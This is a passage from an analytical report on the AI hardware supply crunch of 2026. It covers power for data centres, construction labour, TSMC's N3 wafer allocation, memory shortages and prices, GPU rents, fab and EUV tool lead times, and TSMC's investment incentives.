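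Patel went further and suggested that the country could free 20% of its grid, or about 200 gigawatts, if batteries and rarely used gas plants covered the peak, though he acknowledged that the regulation would be difficult. He put the peak at only 10 to 20% above average demand, but the gap is much wider. The Duke team's 76 gigawatts is about 10% of peak demand, which implies a peak of roughly 760 gigawatts, about two-thirds above the average of about 457. The grid therefore has more idle capacity for most of the year than he described, but covering the peak would also take more new equipment.

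Trials have so far been small. In 2025 the start-up Emerald AI slowed down jobs that could wait on 256 Nvidia processors in Phoenix, cutting their power by 25% for three hours during high demand. That cluster drew well under a megawatt. Texas has applied the idea to much larger sites. By May 2026 its regulators had approved two arrangements that connect data centres directly to existing power plants, one of them for a 760-megawatt data centre beside a 1,099-megawatt gas plant. Holbrook and colleagues report that, within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the data centres must cut their demand or switch to backup, and the plants must return their full output to the grid. How well this works won't be clear until ERCOT has to give that instruction in an emergency.

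Some AI companies already accept less reliable power. Microsoft left backup generators and battery-backed supplies out of the AI processor halls at its Atlanta site because it considered the local grid reliable enough. A training run can stop during an outage and resume from a saved copy. A service that answers users at the busiest hour is harder to interrupt, unless its owner can move the work to another region.

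### Faster buildings and the people to build them

Early power is useful only if the building is ready. xAI reused a warehouse for Colossus 2, and SemiAnalysis counted about 200 megawatts of cooling equipment there within six months of the purchase. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to reach the same amount. Meta dropped its older design and began putting servers in temporary, tent-like structures, aiming to finish each in six months, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). Such structures save time on walls and roofs, but workers still have to install the power and cooling systems.

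Factories can do much of that installation in advance. A supplier might deliver a two-megawatt block with its transformers, switchgear and controls already connected, or a whole row of servers mounted on one frame with its cabling and pipes. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that moving the electrical and mechanical work into a factory cuts on-site labour by about 63% and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%. Patel expects some of these modules to come from Korea, Southeast Asia and China. He also warns that the first companies to adopt new designs may face delays.

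Developers need these savings because they are running short of workers. Holbrook and colleagues put the US shortage at 288,000 workers in 2027. Patel's interviewer said that about 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the US has about 800,000 electricians. If every site used factory-built modules and saved 63% of the labour, the number would fall to about 155,000. Patel called labour a "humongous constraint" but did not expect it to be the main bottleneck. He thought electricians' wages would probably double or triple again and draw in new workers.

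On-site power adds to the demand for labour. A large gas plant needs about one construction worker for every two megawatts at the peak of construction, so workers building the plant for a gigawatt campus can make up a fifth to a quarter of everyone on site. Reciprocating engines need many electricians, who are also needed to build the data centre. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers to assemble the steam equipment, and the United States has only 10,200 of them, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to fall.

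## Early 2026: leading-edge wafers and memory run short

On-site generators and faster construction do not help a company that cannot get chips. On 15 January 2026, a Citigroup analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, how he accounted for data centres' electricity supply when planning capacity. Wei said the cloud companies had told him that their power was already arranged and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". According to the transcript, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and Wei saw no problem there.

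Wei had his own reason to repeat what the cloud companies said, because TSMC announced on the same call that it would raise capital spending from $40.9 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion. Stratechery presents his remark alongside statements from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that demand exceeded supply, but in those statements the companies don't say which input was short.

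TSMC's spending is better evidence than Wei's remark, because TSMC would lose money for years on fabs that nobody needed. Wei admitted that he was "very nervous" about the sum and had spent three or four months checking that the demand was real. TSMC then announced more N3 capacity in April, although it normally stops expanding a process once it reaches the planned size, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei said the capacity was needed for AI and high-performance computing. By July, TSMC had raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

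### AI chips move to N3 together

A year earlier, AI chip designers could still have outbid other customers for wafers. Most of their chips came from TSMC's 5-nanometre family. N3 wafers, which TSMC began selling in 2023, went mainly into phone and PC processors, including those of Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. Patel says Apple still took the vast majority of N3 wafers in 2025.

According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), all the main AI chip families are moving to N3 in 2026. Nvidia is switching from an older process for Blackwell to N3 for Rubin. Google's seventh-generation TPU was already in production on N3 in 2025, and Amazon's Trainium3 followed in early 2026. AMD already used N3 for its MI350X, and its next chip, the MI400, combines N3 and N2 dies. A Rubin rack also needs N3 wafers for its general-purpose processors (CPUs), network switches and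 optical links. Memory uses some N3 capacity too, because some HBM stacks sit on a base die made with that process.

The designers could not move their existing wafer allocations to N3. TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre tools to N3, but Blackwell still needs the older lines and was expected to outsell Rubin in 2026. There was also less capacity left to take from other industries. By March, according to Patel, Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker. Doubling AI purchases would have had little effect on other customers when AI was a small buyer, but now that it is the largest, doubling them would leave little for anyone else.

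### How much of N3 goes to AI

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These are commercial estimates from SemiAnalysis, and outsiders cannot check most of the inputs. The 2026 share includes the CPUs and network chips in AI servers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) attributes all of the 86% to AI accelerators, which probably overstates their share.

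In the model, TSMC also runs N3 at more than 100% of its rated capacity in late 2026. TSMC can do this by getting more wafers from its tools than the rating assumes and by moving some production steps to other fabs.

SemiAnalysis puts smartphone use of N3 at 437,000 wafers in 2026, which allows a rough estimate of total output. If phones used every wafer that AI did not, the total would be a little over a million. PC processors also use some, so it must be higher. AI would therefore get at least 600,000 wafers, enough for about 11 gigawatts of Rubin systems at Patel's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. Blackwell systems would add to those 11 gigawatts, because they use a different process.

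TSMC does not publish each customer's share of N3, but its revenue shows which way those shares are moving. The third-quarter 2026 figures come from 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, and the others come from TSMC's transcripts.

| Quarter | TSMC revenue | N3, share of wafer revenue | High-performance computing, share of revenue | Smartphones, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | 28% | 55% | 32% |
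| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 25% | 61% | 26% |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 30% | 66% | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 33% | 68% | 21% |

High-performance computing is a broad category. AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while the whole category brought in 58%.

Smartphones' falling share of TSMC's revenue exaggerates what phone makers have lost. TSMC's smartphone revenue was about $28 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, roughly 14% more than a year earlier, while its high-performance computing revenue grew by 54% to about $80 billion. Phone makers may still be getting fewer wafers, because some have moved to N2, which is more expensive to produce. But judging by the accounts, AI seems so far to have taken most of the growth rather than driven phones out.

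### Moving wafers from phones to AI

When the N3 lines are full, extra AI chips have to come from wafers that another customer gives up, and phone makers are the largest of the others. In March 2026 their orders still assumed that phone sales would grow slightly that year. Chiam and colleagues expected expensive memory to cut sales by more than 10% instead, and calculated what AI designers could make with the wafers this released:

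| Smartphone wafers moved to AI | Number of wafers | Extra Rubin processors | Or extra seventh-generation TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 700,000 | about 1.5 million |

The second row implies more than six Rubin processors per wafer. At that rate, the figure in the first row should be closer to 140,000, so the published figure was probably rounded down.

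The gain is small when measured in gigawatts. Moving 5% of the smartphone wafers would support 0.4 gigawatts, or 2% of the 20 gigawatts of critical IT power that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. Moving 25% would support 2 gigawatts.

Those gains also depend on memory and packaging. At Patel's ratio of about three memory wafers for every N3 wafer, the 5% case needs another 68,000 memory wafers. Packaging was less of a concern by March, because TSMC was sizing its CoWoS lines to match N3 output and designers could turn to Amkor, ASE or Intel for more packaging.

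Phone makers also seem unlikely to give up many N3 wafers. In January Wei told analysts that TSMC mostly supplies high-end phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to memory prices. A slump in cheap phones would free few N3 wafers, since those phones mostly use older processes. TSMC's smartphone revenue has so far supported his claim, although by July the company was warning that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets.

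### Why memory ran short

HBM is a kind of DRAM, the fast working memory found in every computer and phone. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM for their CPUs. The same companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM, and have to divide their wafers between the two.

HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues, so a maker that switches wafers to HBM gives up about three gigabits of ordinary DRAM for each gigabit of HBM. They expect the ratio to rise to nearly four with HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026.

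Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that buyers want in 2026. If each HBM bit takes three times as much wafer capacity as an ordinary DRAM bit, HBM takes up about 23% of DRAM wafer capacity. At four times as much, it would take up 28%, so the new generation alone could absorb another 5% of the industry's capacity without supplying any more bits.

Each AI processor also carries more HBM, so a designer could need 50% more memory even if it made no more processors than last year. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwell chips, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. Google and Amazon are moving from stacks of eight memory chips to stacks of twelve, and AMD is adding 50%. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at speeds that manufacturers struggle to reach at acceptable yields, which further reduces the usable supply.

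AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's new Vera CPU comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. AI agents add to demand because they need more CPU work alongside the AI processors, and cloud companies are also replacing ageing general-purpose servers.

Memory makers used to favour HBM because it earned higher margins than ordinary DRAM. Then DRAM prices rose so far that its margins matched or passed those on HBM, which the makers had already sold under contract. At least for 2026, they had little reason to move more wafers to HBM. AI chip designers who want more HBM in 2027 will probably have to pay a higher price, and if that leads makers to shift wafers to HBM, ordinary DRAM will become scarcer still.

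TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the memory for a processor with 300 gigabytes of HBM4 would cost $7,200 to $13,200.

Weak sales of phones and PCs free some memory production for HBM, but a wafer yields only a third as many gigabits of HBM as of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free 27,690 million gigabits of ordinary memory, equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. The same wafers would make only about a quarter of the HBM needed that year. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought a fall of 10 to 15% more likely and believed that memory makers had already planned for it.

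### Memory prices and contracts

Most large buyers pay contract prices for memory, which TrendForce tracks and forecasts each quarter. *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (TechNews, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast for the third quarter of 2026, and *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (Evertiq, 2026) reports the one for the fourth. EconoTimes reports the forecasts for 2027.

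| Quarter | Expected rise in ordinary DRAM prices over the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% |

Together, the two forecasts for 2026 amount to a price rise of 24 to 36% in half a year. Prices would then rise by another 8 to 31% during 2027. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects smaller increases and stable prices by about the middle of 2027. Memory could remain scarce even then, because stable prices may still be too high for many buyers.

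The industry's DRAM revenue rose by 24.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to more than $192.6 billion, according to TrendForce's latest figures, from 1 December, reported in Yicai's *北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). That is about four times TSMC's revenue in the same quarter.

TSMC has chosen not to exploit its own shortage in this way. Its chief financial officer said in January that its pricing would "remain strategic, not opportunistic". Its gross margin still rose from 62.3% in late 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC attributed the first-half increase mainly to lower costs and fuller use of its fabs.

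Large buyers have protected themselves with long contracts. According to Yicai, prices rose in the third quarter mainly because North American cloud companies ordered more server memory after they finished negotiating multi-year agreements. Price ceilings in such agreements now cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, so the average price increase understates the increase for other buyers. If prices for the protected half rose by 5% in a quarter, an average rise of 12.5% would mean a 20% rise for everyone else.

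Server memory was still short in the fourth quarter, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Memory makers had raised their output of smaller server modules, but they lacked components and packaging and testing capacity, and could not change their fabs' product mix quickly enough. They were also still moving capacity from phones to servers, so phone makers remained short of memory even as they built fewer phones. PC makers kept buying despite weak sales because they expected tight supplies in 2027. Such buying makes the shortage look worse than current use alone would, and it could stop quickly if buyers came to expect lower prices.

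Rising memory prices also make capital spending a worse guide to new computing capacity. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage would account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe, because TrendForce expected total spending to grow by 50% that year, so spending on everything except memory would have to fall by about 9% during a building boom. But even at 47%, much of the growth in spending pays for more expensive memory instead of more computing.

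### How Nvidia secured its wafers

TSMC rations N3 instead of selling it to the highest bidder, so customers gain by committing early. Patel says that Nvidia placed orders it could not cancel, and was prepared to pay deposits, well before Google or Amazon did. Some of those companies' own chips were running late at the time. When TSMC asked circuit board and memory suppliers whether they could support Nvidia's orders, it found that Nvidia had already secured capacity with them.

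A firm order is valuable to TSMC because most of a fab's costs are fixed once it is built. Stratechery argues that TSMC's cautious building has passed its risk to the cloud companies, which lose revenue when they cannot get enough chips. A customer that signs a non-cancellable order takes on some of TSMC's risk directly and gets wafers in return.

According to Patel, Google moved later, raising its TPU orders several times over six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. Demand for Google's own AI products then jumped. When Google asked for still more wafers, TSMC said it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026. Patel reconstructed this sequence of events from data on wafer orders and data centres, and calls it a "narrative I've spun myself".

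Nvidia's exact share of N3 capacity is uncertain. Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis figure of more than 70% by 2027, and Patel confirmed only that Nvidia was getting the majority. If AI as a whole takes 86%, a share that large would leave at most 16% for Google, Amazon, AMD and every other AI chip designer. The interviewer may have meant Nvidia's share of the AI wafers alone, which would give Nvidia about 60% of N3 and the other AI designers about 26%.

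In April Wei said that TSMC does "not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." Patel disagrees and says that TSMC would rather supply Amazon's Graviton CPU than Amazon's Trainium AI chip, because TSMC expects steadier demand for CPUs. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. Wei would have reason to deny favouritism even if it existed, but TSMC could also have produced much of what SemiAnalysis describes by serving the earliest firm orders first. TSMC has not published its rules for allocating wafers.

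### Rising rents for old processors

The rent for an AI processor normally falls as better ones arrive. If Nvidia could make as many new chips as customers wanted, Patel reasons, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026, once Blackwell was plentiful, and about 70 cents in 2027, once Rubin was too.

Instead, the rent rose, and by March 2026 some AI developers had signed contracts at up to $2.40. In mid-October an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53, but it came from only 36 listings. H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

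Stronger demand explains part of the increase. Newer AI models are cheaper to run and do more valuable work, so the same H100 can earn more than it could three years ago. Anthropic had also signed fewer long contracts than OpenAI, and its revenue then grew much faster than expected. Patel says the company had to look for capacity at short notice, including from cloud companies it would previously have avoided.

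Since high rents alone do not show which input is short, it helps to ask why owners keep their H100s. If electricity were scarce and new chips plentiful, the owner of a powered data hall would do best to replace old processors with Blackwells, which earn much more from the same power:

| | H100 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $2.74 | $9.52 |
| Power per processor | 1.39 kW | about 1.8 kW |
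| Rent per kilowatt each hour | about $2.00 | about $5.30 |

The B200's power use is assumed from that of the related GB200, and the two rents come from different measures taken six weeks apart. But the gap is so wide that even large errors would not eliminate it. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, new equipment costs about 70 cents per kilowatt each hour over five years, far less than the extra $3.30 in rent. When owners rent out their H100s for another two or three years instead of replacing them, the most likely reason is that they cannot get enough Blackwells, which points to a shortage of chips.

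There are other possible reasons. Many older halls cannot supply enough power or cooling for a Blackwell rack, so operators cannot install one there. Customers with running contracts may also refuse to give up their H100s. Rental indices also cover a thin market. Patel says that over 98% of CoreWeave's computing is on contracts longer than three years, so a few urgent buyers can move the price of the rest. A general shortage of chips also does not explain why, in the same November week, the B200's rent rose by 4.7% while the newer B300's fell by 5.7%.

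Memory prices are more direct evidence because they concern a specific input, and they were still rising in December. For wafers, the best recent evidence comes from TSMC. 郑 reports that in October Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large. TSMC was expanding, but its customers kept raising their orders, and Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

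## How long it takes to add chip capacity

TSMC cannot close the gap between supply and demand quickly, however much it spends. According to Stratechery, Wei told analysts in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected that year's spending to add almost nothing to output in 2026, a little in 2027, and much more in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC has to get more wafers out of the fabs it already has.

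### From an empty site to a shipped processor

A chipmaker first needs land, permits, water and a lot of electricity. It can get these fastest where it already runs fabs, as TSMC does in the science park at Tainan in southern Taiwan. Builders then put up the shell and the cleanroom. The cleanroom is harder to build than a data hall because its air must be almost free of particles, its floor must keep vibration away from the tools, and pipes must bring ultrapure water, gases and chemicals to hundreds of machines.

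Suppliers then install the tools, and engineers qualify the line by running test wafers and adjusting each machine until the chips match those from a fab where the process already works. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, was complete by April 2026, according to the news service Focus Taiwan. In October TSMC was still moving tools in and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call. On that schedule, equipping and qualifying the fab will take at least 14 to 17 months after construction.

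Volume production starts well below full output. TSMC began volume production on its N2 process in the last quarter of 2025, and three quarters later N2 accounted for 8% of its wafer revenue. TSMC expects yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

Yield, the share of dies that work, also takes time to rise, and this matters more for AI processors than for phone chips. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and any defect ruins the die it hits. The yield is then

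*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*),

where *A* is the area of the die in square centimetres and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. The largest AI dies measure about 8 square centimetres, and a phone processor about 1. With illustrative defect rates, the model gives these yields:

| Defects per square centimetre | Phone processor | Large AI die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

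Halving the defects gives a phone maker about 5% more usable chips from the same wafers and a designer of AI processors almost 50% more. Real losses are smaller than these figures imply, because designers can switch off the faulty part of a large die and sell the rest. Even so, falling defect rates can keep raising a new fab's output of AI processors long after all its tools are running.

A wafer spends roughly three months in the fab. Epoch AI's estimates then allow 10 to 16 weeks for packaging, assembly and shipping. Together the steps look like this:

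| Step | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to volume production | 2–3 years | Wei, January 2026 |
| Part of that spent on tools and qualification | at least 14–17 months | Second Arizona fab |
| Making the first wafers | about 3 months | Typical for leading-edge chips |
| Finished wafer to shipped processor | 10–16 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Rise to full output | a year or more | N2 since late 2025 |

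The first processors therefore ship about two and a half to three and a half years after construction starts, and the fab reaches full output later. This excludes the time needed to acquire land and permits.

Some projects fall well outside this range. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and planned to start production in 2026. It later pushed the date back to 2028, then brought it forward to 2027, so the project will have taken more than four and a half years. In October 2026, TSMC said it would build an additional N3 fab in Tainan and start production there in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. TSMC did not explain the short schedule, but it had probably prepared the site, or even begun building, before the announcement. Building a fab from nothing would therefore probably take longer.

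### Memory fabs and data centres

Building a memory fab involves the same steps and takes about as long. SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to build a DRAM fab called M15X on its existing campus in Cheongju, South Korea, and began installing tools 18 months later. Micron started construction of its first new fab in Idaho in October 2023. In late 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, more than three and a half years after construction started.

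HBM adds two steps. The maker has to stack the finished memory chips on separate production lines, and the buyer has to test the stacks with its processor before accepting them. If a stack runs too hot or too slowly, the maker may have to redesign it, and meanwhile a finished fab adds nothing to that buyer's supply.

These lead times help explain the memory shortage of 2026. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in the slump of 2023 and had little reason to start new fabs. Any fab they approved after prices rose sharply in late 2025 would normally open in 2028. New memory supply in 2027 therefore has to come mostly from projects already under way and from existing cleanrooms with space for more tools.

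A data centre is quicker. The building usually takes one to two years, and the grid connection about three. For a company to switch on processors that ship at the end of 2029, construction of the fab has to start between the middle of 2026 and the middle of 2027. The company can wait until 2028 to start the data centre building, but it should request the grid connection by the end of 2026 unless it plans to generate its own power.

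The chipmaker therefore has to commit to a large, specialised investment while its customers can still change their minds about the data centres. It also has fewer ways to catch up if it starts late, because it cannot rent a leading-edge fab the way a developer without a grid connection can rent turbines at a high price.

### What TSMC is spending and building

TSMC's accounts show how its spending has changed since the chip shortage of the pandemic:

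| Year | Capital spending | Change | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30 billion | | 53% |
| 2022 | $36 billion | +21% | 48% |
| 2023 | $30 billion | −16% | 44% |
| 2024 | $30 billion | −2% | 33% |
| 2025 | $41 billion | +37% | 33% |
| 2026, planned | $60–64 billion | +52% | 35% |

The last row uses the midpoint of TSMC's planned capital spending range and its forecast of 44% revenue growth. In October, TSMC raised that forecast from slightly above 40% but left the spending budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

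Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reports that about 70% of TSMC's capital budget for 2025 is for advanced processes, 10 to 20% is for specialty chips, and 10 to 20% is for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. If the split is the same in 2026, TSMC will spend $42 billion to $45 billion on advanced processes.

TSMC says it is too early to give a figure for 2027, but it expects to spend significantly more in 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. It spent about $101 billion from 2023 to 2025. The average analyst forecast for 2027, which 张 takes from Bloomberg, is $75 billion. At that rate, TSMC would pass the earlier total by about the middle of 2027, about 18 months before the period ends. Goldman Sachs expects it to spend $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion.

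Accounts of the October call differ on how many projects this pays for. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) and the summary in 张's article both give nearly 25 fabs. In the transcript below that summary, Wei says nearly 20, and 郑 reports the same number. The lower figure also fits Wei's breakdown of 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, which makes 18 or 19. Some of these are packaging plants, so the number of new wafer fabs is smaller.

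Four of the projects add N3 capacity, the kind that AI chip designers were shortest of in 2026:

| N3 fab | Position in October 2026 | Volume production due |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building finished, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |

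In April TSMC had given the Arizona date only as the second half of 2027, so the newer date is a small improvement. The Japanese fab was already under construction in October 2025, so it will take at least two and a quarter years, which fits Wei's rule.

None of these fabs could add capacity in 2026. To increase output sooner, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to N3, sharing tools among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, and getting more wafers from each tool. These methods avoid the wait for a new cleanroom, but each can add only a limited amount of capacity, and converting 5-nanometre tools leaves less capacity for Blackwell chips.

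Building abroad also costs more. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in later years. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, four points would come to $7 billion a year. This is one reason for TSMC to build urgently needed fabs in Tainan, where it can also build faster.

### How ASML builds an EUV tool

A finished cleanroom is no use without ASML's EUV tools, which TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers all need. An EUV tool prints a pattern with light of such a short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, that air and glass absorb it. The light therefore has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses.

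The tool makes EUV light by dropping about 50,000 beads of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. A laser hits each bead twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors carry the light to a mask with the chip's pattern and then to the wafer. Even the best mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten mirrors (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). This is why the source has to be so powerful and why a small flaw in any mirror matters.

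ASML assembles the tool in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, but depends on a few specialists for the most difficult parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and polishes them to within a fraction of a nanometre. Trumpf, also German, builds the laser. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source, and ASML's plant in Connecticut makes the module that holds and moves the mask. The finished tool has about 100,000 parts. ASML tests it, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it in the customer's cleanroom.

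ASML can increase output only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. If Zeiss can deliver mirrors for only 65 tools, ASML cannot build more than 65, even with extra lasers and a larger assembly hall. Zeiss cannot raise its output quickly just by spending more, because it builds much of its own polishing and measuring equipment and has to train the people who use it. Each supplier also has few other customers for what it makes, so it needs to believe that the orders will last before it expands.

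ASML has expanded its plans through 2026 as its customers have made commitments. In April, ASML (2026) reported that chipmakers were speeding up their expansion, backed by long-term agreements with their own customers. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 low-NA EUV tools, the standard type, and around 130 immersion tools, an older kind that prints coarser layers. It planned to raise both by 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% increase for 2028.

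| ASML capacity, tools a year | 2026 | 2027, planned | 2028, with another 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV | 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
| Immersion | 130 | about 170 | about 220 |

Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML now expects its planned supply to fall short of demand in both years and is looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML benefits when buyers believe its tools are scarce, but its commitment to expand and its rising sales support its account of demand. It sold 67 new lithography systems of all kinds in the first quarter, 86 in the second and 113 in the third.

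Growth of 30% a year is far slower than the growth of CoWoS packaging in 2024 and 2025. But tools last for many years, so ASML's yearly output adds to the industry's stock, and chip production would keep growing even if that output stayed flat. Under the plans in the table, ASML would deliver about 260 low-NA tools from 2026 to 2028.

Chipmakers can also upgrade tools they already own to process more wafers an hour. ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter to €3.3 billion in the third, more than it had forecast. Upgrades need no new cleanroom, so they are one of the few ways to add output within a year.

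ASML also sells a more advanced EUV tool, called High-NA, which can print finer lines because its mirrors collect light from a wider angle. It will not ease TSMC's capacity shortage this decade. Wei said in October that TSMC would start using it in 2030, when he expects it to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

Patel's March interview has a chapter headed with the prediction that ASML will be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. ASML has raised its plans considerably since then, but its October statement still supports the direction of his forecast, because even the larger plan leaves customers short. Because of this shortage, TSMC may be unable to turn a bigger budget into more wafers before 2028. TSMC's chief financial officer said in October that equipment was in tight supply and that the company was working with its suppliers well in advance.

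### Who pays when there are too few fabs

TSMC could have built more capacity before tools became so scarce. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that it had good reasons not to, but that the decision is hurting its customers. If demand fails to appear, TSMC still bears nearly all the cost of a new fab, and the surplus capacity pushes down its prices for years. Wei said that careless investment would be a "big disaster" for TSMC.

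If TSMC builds too little, it loses some possible profit but still fills all its fabs, while the cloud companies lose much more. Thompson thinks the cloud companies overlook this danger because lost revenue never appears in their accounts and having too few chips to sell does not bankrupt a company.

A rough calculation with TSMC's own margin shows how strong the incentive is. In the third quarter of 2026, every $100 of sales cost TSMC about $34 to produce. Treat all of that as the fixed cost of the fabs, and suppose TSMC considers adding 10% to its capacity:

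| Result for TSMC, per $100 of existing sales | If demand appears | If it does not | Chance of demand needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only the new fab | +$6.60 | −$3.40 | 34% |
| If a glut also cuts all wafer prices by 10% | +$6.60 | −$13.40 | 67% |

Expansion is dangerous for TSMC because it would lower the price of all its other wafers. If an empty fab were the only risk, TSMC's high margins would let it build even for demand that would probably never come. Its customers would save $10 from the same fall in price, so they would want the fab even if demand was unlikely. The two sides can therefore agree on the forecast and still disagree about how much to build. The 10% price cut is an assumption, and a deeper cut would make TSMC more cautious.

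Thompson bases his argument on spending. The cloud companies began to invest heavily soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but TSMC's spending fell in 2023 and again in 2024. Fabs started in those years would have opened in 2025 and 2026. He concludes that TSMC has held back the whole industry and will still be doing so in 2028, because the cloud companies' spending is growing faster than TSMC's.

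His argument fits 2026 better than 2025. He infers from the cloud companies' complaints in late 2025 that TSMC had already cost them a lot of money. But at that time AI chip designers could still have outbid other customers for wafers, and several of the largest chip buyers lacked data centre buildings with power. By 2026 the N3 lines were full, and a fab begun in 2023 would have been very useful.

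The mistake is also easier to see now than it was then. TSMC had just finished two years of record investment, prompted by the pandemic boom, when its revenue fell by about 9% in 2023 as sales of phones and computers slumped. AI chips were a small part of its business, and it had reason to wait before expanding for another boom.

TSMC denies that it is holding back. In October Wei said that it wanted to win every order it could. TSMC plans capacity with its customers and their customers, and now sends its own teams to American data-centre sites to check on construction and power. Over the year it also raised its budget by about $8 billion and kept adding N3 fabs.

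Most of the increase in TSMC's investment, though, has followed its sales. It plans to invest 35% of its revenue in 2026, about the same share as in the two previous years and well below that of 2021 and 2022. If it spent the $75 billion that analysts expect in 2027, the rise would be 21%, less than half the rise in 2026. Wei's answer shows that TSMC believes in the demand, but the incentive Thompson describes would lead even a confident company to build less capacity than its customers want.

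Firm orders like Nvidia's weaken that incentive, and the long-term agreements that ASML mentioned in April suggest that other customers have made similar commitments. These commitments protect TSMC against an empty fab, but not against falling prices after they end, and a fab lasts longer than most agreements.

### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

Thompson argues that competition would increase capacity. If TSMC feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, it would build more fabs, and its rivals' fabs would add further capacity. But no customer wants to be the first to switch. A chip design works only on the process it was made for, and moving it to another company's process takes years. The customer also risks a worse chip and a late launch, to save money on a part that makes up a small share of the system's cost.

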